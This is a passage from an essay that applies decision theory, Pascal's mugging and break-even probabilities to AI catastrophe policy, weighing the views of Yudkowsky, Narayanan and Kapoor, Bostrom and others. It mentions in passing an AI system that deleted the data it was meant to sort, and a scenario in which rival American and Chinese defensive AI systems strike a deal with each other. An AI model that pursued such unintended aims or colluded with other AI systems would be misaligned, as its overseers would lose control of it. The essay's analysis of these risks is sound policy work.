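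Whether p falls fast enough is a separate question. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue, with Pascal proposing a formula in which the probability drops as fast as the number of promised days grows. The mugger responds with a Boss who can multiply the number of people making the promise. When Pascal switches to a steeper formula, the mugger asks what reason he has for it, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal can't give one.

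People who call preparation for AI a Pascal's mugging may mean that the claimed limit will almost certainly hold, that nobody can say how likely it is to fail, or that nothing they do will affect the outcome. A good response to one of these objections may not address the others.

### "It almost certainly won't happen"

Societies guard against many things that almost certainly won't happen. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators throughout their careers, although engine failures cause crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers search for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of such an impact this century is perhaps one in a million or lower. Hardly anyone thinks the pilots' training is a case of Pascal's mugging. Under the ordinary break-even rule, it would be excessive only if it cost more than it saved.

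Whether a probability is small also depends on the period over which it is measured. Crossing a road once without looking is very unlikely to injure anyone, but doing it every day for a lifetime is dangerous. Likewise, a claimed AI limit that is safe to trust for any given week may not be safe to trust for a decade.

Yudkowsky thinks people often infer a small probability from large stakes. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he describes a listener who hears about a huge payoff, notices that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, and concludes without any support that it is tiny. Pascal's wager was a bad argument because the probability was minute and equally likely gods offered the opposite bargain, not because the reward was large.

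He returns to the subject in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013), which recounts an exchange about whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi why he had dismissed the idea as "Nuts!" Fermi said there was only a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote when you may die of it.

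Yudkowsky denies that this example supports multiplying small chances by large losses, although it appears to. As far as he knows, Fermi had no physical reason for a number as low as ten per cent, and he suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. A sceptic who makes up probabilities can always choose a smaller one, so Yudkowsky's remedy is to estimate the chance honestly in the first place. He also opposes relying on tiny probabilities, and expects people who build their lives around a 1-in-10,000 chance of something enormous to fail.

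That is hard to reconcile with the pilots unless one considers how much time each precaution takes. A pilot spends a few days a year in simulators, whereas Yudkowsky is talking about a whole career. A one-in-10,000 chance can be enough to justify the simulator training but far too small to justify the career. He adds that someone worried about the fate of the world should be able to find a more probable threat of the same size to work on instead.

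The objection that the chance is tiny succeeds only if the chance is tiny compared with the break-even probability, and the objector has to show that it is. In the case of the teacher's limit, the chance clearly wasn't that small. For extinction, many objectors say that nobody can put a figure on the chance.

### "Nobody knows the number"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay Tokson was replying to. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

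A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as a car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. But extinction by AI has no reference class of similar cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a trusted model. Astronomers partly do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. No comparable model exists for technological progress and its governance.

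That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". As evidence, they cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which specialists spent months trying to persuade one another. The table gives the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
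| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| **Forecasting experts** | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Both medians are thousands of times higher than one in a million, so if these figures were meaningful, the objection that the chance is too small to matter would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the figures are meaningful. They report that the forecasters' written reasons contained no quantitative models and that few participants changed their minds.

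The best track record doesn't settle whom to trust, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor show, a record can't reveal the error that matters here, which is exaggerating rare dangers. They compare a forecaster who always states the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every rare danger, some of them ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first outscore him under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. The opposite mistake is easy to detect, because under the first rule a forecaster's score can never recover if an event he gave zero probability happens. Someone unsure of his estimate therefore has a reason to report the high end of it.

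Tokson replies that extinction by AI is unprecedented only as a whole. He would estimate three parts separately and multiply them, and he finds precedents for each. Machines already beat people at games and other narrow tasks. One system deleted the data it was supposed to sort quickly, a small case of AI pursuing the wrong aim. Since humans came to dominate the planet, less capable species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. He concedes that history is an imperfect guide, but says this is true when forecasting anything new.

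His method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement much. If precedent only narrows each of the three parts to somewhere between 10% and 90%, their product lies anywhere between 0.1% and 73%. Any value in that range justifies a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.01%, but the range is too wide to settle whether to adopt one with a break-even probability of 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor nearly accept this distinction, since they think governments most need to justify their numbers when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly, as with restrictions on openly released models. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using the forecasts.

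Their argument also works against confident sceptics. If nobody can justify a probability of 10%, nobody can justify one in a billion either, and someone who doesn't guard against a danger because "AI can't do that" is relying on some low probability. The argument is about extinction, so it has less force against forecasts about narrower limits, which people can check against outcomes.

Pascal's mugging also depends on p having no basis in evidence. A one-in-a-million chance of an asteroid impact is not a mugging, because astronomers calculate it from observations and would not change it if someone described the impact more vividly. When p could as easily be one in a thousand as one in a billion, the evidence no longer constrains the answer, so the answer depends entirely on L.

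### "Nothing I do will matter"

The charge of Pascal's mugging turns on the probability that an action would avert the catastrophe. People who work on AI safety often answer the charge by saying that the risk of catastrophe is high, perhaps 10% or more, but a high overall risk doesn't guarantee that a particular action has a substantial chance of averting it. Suppose astronomers give an asteroid an even chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger in an alley offers to push it aside with his mind in return for your wallet. You are still being mugged despite the high risk, because the chance that giving him your wallet would prevent the impact is minute.

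This probability enters the break-even rule through e, so a mugger can exploit the rule even if he can't manipulate p. If a precaution either prevents all the harm or does nothing, e is the chance that it works, and p × e is the chance that it makes the difference. Suppose p is 50%, L is a quadrillion and e is one in a trillion. The expected benefit is then 0.5 × 1,000, or 500 units, so the rule recommends paying 2 units to the man in the alley.

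The objection is strongest when an individual is asked to give up a career or a fortune. It is much weaker for a government, which can pass laws, test models and pay for research, and so has a fair chance of affecting the outcome if anyone does. It is weaker still for the teacher, because her exam protects her own pupils' marks whatever the rest of the world does.

Even for individuals, a small chance of making the difference isn't always a sign of mugging. If 10,000 people each lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in a million, and their efforts add up, together they lower it by one percentage point. If that is a good bet for the group, it would be odd to say that each member is being mugged. Similarly, a single vote in a national election has a tiny chance of being decisive, but the result affects millions. Yudkowsky makes the same point about money. An extra dollar for a large project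 can only slightly raise its chance of success, but he would call that Pascal's wager only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success.

Small chances of averting a catastrophe can be added together only if each measure lowers the risk on balance. A measure that could avert a catastrophe may also make it more likely, for instance by leading people to trust an unsafe system. Those who want to prepare therefore need to estimate the net effect of their measures, and citing the overall risk isn't enough.

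### What each way out costs

Philosophers have tried to repair decision theory so that it doesn't tell you to pay the mugger, but every repair has a drawback. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) shows that any theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose you are sure of one more happy year of life. Someone offers you a series of swaps, each of which multiplies your chance of winning by 0.99 and makes the prize as many times larger as you like. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 2,000 of them your chance of getting anything is about one in 500 million.

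If you accept every swap, you are reckless, because you have given up a sure thing for almost no chance of an enormous gain. If you stop at some point, you are timid, because you turn down a gain of any size to avoid a slight increase in risk. You could also approve of each swap and still prefer your original year to the final ticket, but then you deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because you were afraid of being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because a lottery ticket might win.

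Many economists would put a ceiling on utility, so that further losses count for less and less and their total never exceeds a fixed amount. If the teacher's ceiling is 10,000 units, her break-even probability for the exam can't drop below 0.04%, however terrible the story. But two disasters that are both near the ceiling count as almost equally bad, even if one kills a thousand times as many people as the other, so she would give up very little to avoid risking the worse one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes another problem. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, the importance of a further loss depends on how close the world already is to it, so one would have to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do about AI.

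Another remedy, which goes back at least to the eighteenth-century mathematicians d'Alembert and Buffon, is to ignore any outcome whose probability is small enough. This stops the mugger, but the result depends on where one sets the threshold and how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose an official ignores every chance below 1 in 10,000. A limit with a 4% chance of falling in the next two years has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of falling on any given day, so if he considers the days one by one, he will ignore the whole risk. With a threshold, a tiny difference in probability could also decide whether a risk justifies enormous expense or none.

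Wilkinson doubts that intuition is a good guide to how small a probability must be before we can ignore it, because people neglect probabilities that are not small. In one study he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one without risk. Someone who thinks a claimed AI limit is "too unlikely to fall to bother about" may therefore be ignoring a 1% chance that it will.

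Hiller and Hasan extend the reply about many gods to the mugger, without changing the probabilities or the values. Once the mugger has raised the possibility of a huge reward for paying, Pascal should also consider possibilities that nobody has mentioned. Some other stranger might give him just as many happy days for refusing. Given what Pascal knows, that is no less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out and he should keep his wallet. Yudkowsky had warned that any slight imbalance between them would dominate the decision. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to think an imbalance favours either choice. If anything, the demand for money is evidence against the mugger, since someone with such powers would be unlikely to need it.

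This seems the most useful remedy for AI, because it rules out the magic but keeps the ordinary risks. Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal can't dismiss the slight harm his car's emissions may do, since emissions are more likely to make the world worse than better. The same holds for the teacher, who has no equally good reason to think a supervised exam would cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The remedy is harder to apply to speculation about the distant future, where we can't easily tell which risks are symmetrical. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), the mugger asks for a pint and argues only from plausible facts about humanity's long-term prospects and the tiny effect everyday actions have on them. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these risks cancel, but they don't work out which.

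Finally, one can accept the conclusion. Wilkinson defends what he calls fanaticism, the view that for any probability above zero and any sure benefit, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. He considers a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with perhaps a 1-in-10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He agrees that choosing the research is counterintuitive, but argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications, including the dependence on ancient Egypt and absurd sensitivity to slight differences in probability. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, reaches a weaker version of the view from other premises: preferences must not run in a circle, any outcome could be better or worse than it is, and, roughly, one should not choose what is worse whatever happens (a minimal principle of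 dominance). Beckstead and Thomas examine the costs of both recklessness and timidity without fully embracing either.

Fanaticism would help advocates of precaution less than they might expect. If a minute chance of extinction can justify any restriction on AI, a minute chance that AI would secure a vast and happy future can also justify removing every restriction, and the decision then depends on who imagines the larger stakes.

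Some philosophers would rather rely less on the calculation. In Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) goes further, holding that we can set decision theory aside without being irrational when huge values make it break down. That advice is reasonable for someone facing a mugger, but an official deciding about AI needs some way to tell that the calculation has started to break down.

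### Capping the loss

We can test this by capping L at a loss with historical precedent and checking whether the case for preparing still holds. Suppose an official wants to guard against AI systems that help people design pathogens. He takes the Covid-19 pandemic as his precedent and puts its cost at $10 trillion. Someone else urges him to use $1,000 trillion, to represent the end of civilisation. The costs and effects of the two precautions below are invented.

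| Precaution | C | e | Break-even with L capped at $10 trillion | Break-even with L at $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | $100 million | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Halting the research | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% |

If the official thinks the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 1%, testing passes even with the cap on losses. He can adopt it without an opinion on extinction, so the mugging objection doesn't apply. Halting the research fails with the cap and seems to pass without it, so the case for halting depends on the unprecedented part of the loss. He also can't reuse his 1% there, because it was the chance of another Covid. He needs the chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation, and to defend that figure he has to answer Narayanan and Kapoor.

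A cap that keeps the official from counting unprecedented harm from the research must also keep the research's defenders from counting unprecedented cures among the losses from halting it.

A precaution that fails the test may still be right. Unprecedented losses do happen, and Yudkowsky discards any rule of reasoning that would doom a planet that really was in danger. The cap would be such a rule if it were applied permanently, and it would have all the faults of a ceiling on utility. As a test, it only shows which cases depend on extreme stakes and so need much better evidence for p. The test also works badly with the wrong precedent. In 1939, an official who capped the loss from a nuclear chain reaction at the worst explosion on record would have set L far too low, but the death toll of the First World War would have been a suitable cap. The precedent should match the kind of harm that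 people fear, even if its cause was quite different.

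## The case that too much caution does serious harm

The break-even probability rises with C, the cost of the precaution, so someone can accept the claimed size of a danger and still object to the cost of guarding against it. The history teacher's supervised exam cost only 2 units. Critics of strict AI policy argue that advocates of precaution treat every measure as if it cost that little, when some would cost far more and might even cause the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent.

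Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize extinction forecasts, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people in control throughout. If they are right, drastic measures against a superintelligent machine would be unnecessary and would make AI's ordinary harms worse.

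### What overcaution costs

The most direct harm is that people go without a benefit while a restriction lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such benefits come only after long experimentation. Electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. A rule that fixes categories too early can obstruct this experimentation. If a law labels all of insurance "high-risk", software that reads scanned forms may face the same requirements as software that decides claims. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose regulation as such, and they credit a 2000 American law that made electronic signatures legally valid with helping online commerce grow.

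The warning from Sarma and colleagues that compliance costs favour large firms applies most clearly to licences. Narayanan and Kapoor add that licences would also harm safety, because if only a few companies are allowed to build the most advanced models, only their employees will have the access needed to study them closely.

Restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also affect defenders. Google finds security flaws in open-source software more effectively since adding language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs to find the ones that break it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made their models refuse such work, the people who protect critical systems would lose this help, while a determined attacker could train their own model.

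Too much caution can also restrict people's freedom, a harm that is hard to quantify. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model may do that, whereas funding defences against AI-assisted attacks restricts nobody. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect very fast progress, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's own wish to stop AI from entrenching discrimination may not meet this standard either. That is a fair objection, since the principle must apply equally to both sides' beliefs. The principle can still require a stronger justification for a heavier restriction.

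Precaution against distant dangers may also draw attention away from present ones. Narayanan and Kapoor list job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the harms that matter most if AI is a normal technology, and they complain that safety research focuses on dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project answers that, at the major AI conferences, papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) by at least ten to one. That ratio makes it hard to argue that research on catastrophe has crowded out other research, but it is little evidence of how legislators spend their time.

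### Why these costs are easy to miss

If a rule slows the software that would have found a drug, and the drug reaches patients three years late, the deaths in those years are recorded as deaths from the disease, with no mention of the rule. The official who wrote the rule will never meet anyone who can show that it harmed them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions on AI.

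Political incentives help to hide the harm of too much caution. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that restrictions on AI companies are morally satisfying, because they burden the firms that create the risk, and easy to adopt, because the executive branch can often act alone. Helping hospitals and schools defend themselves requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. The cost of that help therefore appears in a public budget, while much of the burden of restrictions falls on companies and their would-be customers.

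But the benefits of a successful precaution are just as hard to see, since nobody can point to the attack that a safeguard prevented. Critics also can't settle the matter by assigning a huge number to a cost they haven't measured. Narayanan and Kapoor object when forecasters turn a feeling about extinction into a probability, and the same objection applies to anyone who turns a feeling about lost innovation into a value for C.

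### The price of delay for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. To quantify the harm of waiting, he notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. He thinks a superintelligence that shared our aims could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

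His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have on average 40 years left to live. With it, everyone would face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

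(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would allow a risk of no more than 33%.

Bostrom also calculates how long people should wait to launch while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the chance that a launch kills everyone is 50% today and falls by a twentieth each year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is in about nine years, when the chance is still 32%. By then, about one person in forty would die during another year's wait, which outweighs what another year of research would gain. If research cut the risk by a fifth each year, the wait would be about seven years and the remaining risk about 10%. In more elaborate versions, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to test, so he favours moving quickly until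 then and pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Only people who expect AI to become extremely capable can make this argument. Someone who dismisses the danger because they think AI will never surpass human scientists can't also count the loss of cures that a superhuman AI would discover as a harm of caution. The original table gave C the same value whether the limit fell or held, but in Bostrom's case most of C arises only if the limit falls, because the ability that creates the danger would also produce the cures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, so they can't use his figures either.

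Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out every future generation, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers care about them. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers the gamble for humanity as a whole. It suggests that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. A risk of a few per cent is still large, though far below 32%.

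Häggström also doubts that people alive today have the preferences Bostrom's model assumes. He suspects most would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds nothing about consent in Bostrom's paper.

A launch could also raise average life expectancy in a way that people would find intolerable. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. In that case, a launch certain to kill 96 people in every 100 would satisfy the inequality if the other four lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, so a rise in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch. Bostrom doesn't claim that it is, and he says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In a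 discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though it might be part of the correct view. His paper is most useful as a correction to anyone who assumes that a long halt does no harm.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that some precautions make catastrophe more likely. They mainly criticise nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain a powerful AI capability, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm from any source and recover from it.

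They doubt that nonproliferation can last. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, the cost of training keeps falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and possible to track, but AI has no equivalent. Their 2026 essay estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Governments that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to restrict more and more.

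"AI as Normal Technology" calls nonproliferation brittle because, if it fails, people may be worse off than if it had never been tried. A leak of one model's parameters, or a cheaper way of training, could release the capability all at once into a society that had relied on restricted access and neglected its other defences. Nonproliferation also leaves more products dependent on fewer models, so a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s exploited the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows. And it concentrates power in the companies and officials who control access.

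Resilience relies on many separate defences. After the first computer worms, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing fixes, but nobody restricted access to computers. Against engineered pathogens, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not the attack involved AI.

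They admit that the early internet was not reassuring at the time. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the harm. Resilience is a weaker substitute for restriction when the first attack could be the worst. A society can recover from a day-long website outage and learn from it, but a pandemic leaves much less room to learn.

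The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading a capability helps governments to respond. It asks whether officials who wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The example shows that a chokepoint is useful while the government has one, but Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about what happens when it disappears. The Project's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that giving defenders better AI won't protect anyone if that AI is misaligned. In one of its scenarios, American and Chinese systems built to guard against each other strike a deal instead.

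Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, and that open releases and other ways of promoting competition might make one harder to control. Their preferred policy of promoting competition therefore carries its own risk, and the choice between the two policies depends partly on whether the claimed limit holds and superintelligence is impossible.

### The American restrictions on encryption

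Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They offer three criteria for how extraordinary an intervention is. The first is whether it restricts people because of anticipated harm, without evidence that the harm has occurred. Such a restriction is even more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative exists. The second is whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse. The third is whether it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention can be extraordinary without meeting all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

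Their main precedent is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The American government feared that encryption software would let criminals hide their communications from the police. It imposed export controls, proposed a compulsory back door for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

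On their account, the policy did badly on every term of the break-even rule that the government could influence. Its effectiveness was low, because people could copy the software so easily that protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of RSA, a widely used encryption method. Its cost was potentially enormous, but officials had little reason to notice because most of the businesses that would depend on encryption did not exist yet. The back door would also have created a new danger, since a thief who found it could have used it too.

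The case is limited as evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan chose it knowing how it ended, as people do when they retell Rutherford's remark, and they don't estimate how much crime encryption has since concealed. It shows that a precaution can do far more harm than its supporters expect, but not that the fear behind it was baseless. The courts and the executive also corrected the mistake, and correcting one would be harder after an international ban. Their other precedents don't all support the same conclusion. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime, so legislators kept some protection while removing most of the burden.

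### Adding the risk that preparation creates

The break-even rule so far assumes that the worst a precaution can do is waste its cost. Let r be the probability that preparing causes an additional loss as large as L. The expected loss from preparing becomes C + p × (1 − e) × L + r × L, and comparing this with p × L gives a new condition:

p × e − r > C / L

With the teacher's earlier figures (p of 10%, e of 0.5 and C / L of 2%), the exam was 3 units better than doing nothing. Now suppose there is a 3% chance that the exam paper leaks and discredits the whole course. The expected harm from a leak is 3 units, which cancels the exam's advantage.

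| r | Expected loss if she prepares (10 if she doesn't) | Break-even probability with L at 100 | Break-even probability with L at a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4% | 4 in a trillion |
| 1% | 8 | 6% | 2% |
| 3% | 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 12 | 14% | 10% |

The last column changes the argument about Pascal's mugging. When r was zero, anyone could justify the exam by describing a big enough disaster. With r at 3%, a larger L makes C negligible but can't bring the break-even probability below 6%, because the disaster that preparation might cause grows along with the one it might prevent. Maximin favoured the exam at any probability when r was zero. It now rejects the exam even if r is one in a billion, because the worst outcome of preparing is a loss of at least 102, against 100 for doing nothing.

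Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire, and several could contribute to r. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or, through a national security exemption, to the military. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become totalitarian. He also mentions that calls for a pause might lead only to paperwork and delay, but those harms belong in C, since r covers only losses on the scale of L.

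He considers a pause least dangerous when the leading developer uses its own head start to pause, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban could last much longer and would need much stronger enforcement. The value of r therefore depends on a measure's design as well as its purpose, and is at least as hard to estimate as p.

### Bans, licences and monitoring

The AI Futures Project calls part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case a strawman. It does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone, and it expects corporate systems to become dangerous long before open ones do. Its version of nonproliferation is rules for companies and treaties between governments. But if open models are only months behind, rules on what companies may release would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only those months. Governments could get a longer delay only by stopping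 companies from developing the capability or by restricting open models too. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to specify which of these steps they would support.

The Project is more persuasive about what to do when nobody knows the odds. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic, while the other distrusted such models and thought the worst outcomes unlikely. The Project argues that the second camp, like those who set aside "speculative" AI risks, treated deep uncertainty as proof of safety. It admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. The criticism applies to anyone who would wait for the evidence before doing anything, but it applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to start strengthening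 their defences now.

Both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and the Project describes its opponents as perhaps 75% allies. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures, and call export controls on chips modest. The case against overcaution therefore applies much more strongly to bans and licences than to monitoring or planning, which are closer to no-regret measures.

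For the official worried about AI-designed pathogens, halting the research broke even at 0.2% with L at $1,000 trillion. If the halt has a 1% chance of causing a comparable disaster (r), that threshold rises to 2.2%. Testing models before release broke even at 0.01% with L at $10 trillion. Underestimating the cost of testing tenfold would raise that threshold only to 0.1%, still below the 1% chance he assigns to the danger. But he assumed that testing prevents only a tenth of the harm, and a precaution that weak is worthwhile only if r is very small. If people took a passed test as proof of safety and relaxed their other defences, an r of just 0.1% would push the threshold above 1%, and he would do better not to test.

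## The case for cheap steps now and costly ones on a signal

So far the history teacher could either introduce the exam at the start of the course or never introduce it. She could also leave the course as it is, monitor what machines can write, and switch to the exam when one produces a passable essay. Most decisions about AI allow something similar. A government can take inexpensive steps now and delay the expensive ones until it sees a sign that AI is starting to overcome the limit, provided the sign comes early enough to act on.

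### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls the problem behind such plans the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The evidence is slow to emerge partly because developers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do. Companies also keep much of what they learn about their own systems private for commercial reasons, so officials may lack evidence that already exists.

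In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring too high a standard of proof before acting leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They point out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. They propose that the first rules produce evidence by helping people identify and study the risks of AI.

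Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies, but Sarma and colleagues do, after setting out both sides of the argument from unequal costs. (Language models drafted most of their study, so it should be judged more on its arguments than on its authority.) They look for actions that do reasonably well in many possible futures, without choosing between the side that fears being unprepared and the side that fears overreacting. A government that can evaluate AI systems will benefit whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs only if it arrives late. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state which assumption a policy depends on and to revisit the policy as evidence accumulates.

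That advice sorts policies into two groups but doesn't cover when a particular step should wait. An official can work that out by adding one quantity to the break-even rule.

### When waiting is the better choice

Let s be the chance that, if the limit falls, it does so with too little notice to prepare. Notice is the time between the first clear sign that a limit is falling and the first serious harm. A teacher who waits for a sign faces three possibilities:

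- The limit holds, with probability 1 − p, and she loses nothing.
- The limit falls with enough notice, with probability p × (1 − s). She pays C for the exam and suffers the harm it can't prevent, (1 − e) × L.
- The limit falls with too little notice, with probability p × s, and she suffers the whole of L.

Her expected loss if she prepares now is still C + p × (1 − e) × L. Preparing now is therefore better than waiting when

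C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × (1 − s) × [C + (1 − e) × L] + p × s × L

Collecting the terms in C on the left and the terms in L on the right gives

C × [1 − p × (1 − s)] < p × s × e × L

The bracket on the left is the chance that a teacher who waits never has to pay for the exam, so the left side is her expected saving from waiting. The right side is the expected harm from waiting. If s is 1, no sign ever comes in time, and the formula reduces to the original rule, C < p × e × L. If s is 0, a sign always comes in time, so the right side is zero and she should wait no matter how likely the limit is to fall.

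With C at 2, L at 100, e at 0.5 and p at 10%, the condition is 1.8 + 0.2 × s < 5 × s, so the teacher should prepare now only if s is above 37.5%. If s is 20%, waiting has an expected loss of 6.16, against 7 for preparing now. If s is 50%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 7.6. Preparing now is still better than doing nothing, which has an expected loss of 10, so a teacher who waits has to watch for the sign and act on it.

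The formula assumes that an exam arranged in a hurry costs no more than one arranged in advance, and that signs are never false. Suppose that a late exam costs twice as much and that, when the limit holds, she sees a false sign one time in five and switches. With s at 20%, either change alone would leave waiting the better choice, but together they raise its expected loss to 7.04, slightly more than the 7 for preparing now. The choice also depends heavily on s, and the best guide to s is how much warning there was before earlier limits fell.

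The rule also explains why cheap steps should come first. The next table applies it to the teacher's three earlier options, comparing each step taken now with the same step taken after a signal.

| Option | C | e | Act now if s is above (p = 10%) | Act now if s is above (p = 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare exam paper in a drawer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9% | 2% |
| Half the marks moved to an exam | 2 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 10% |
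| No home essays at all | 20 | 0.9 | never | 67% |

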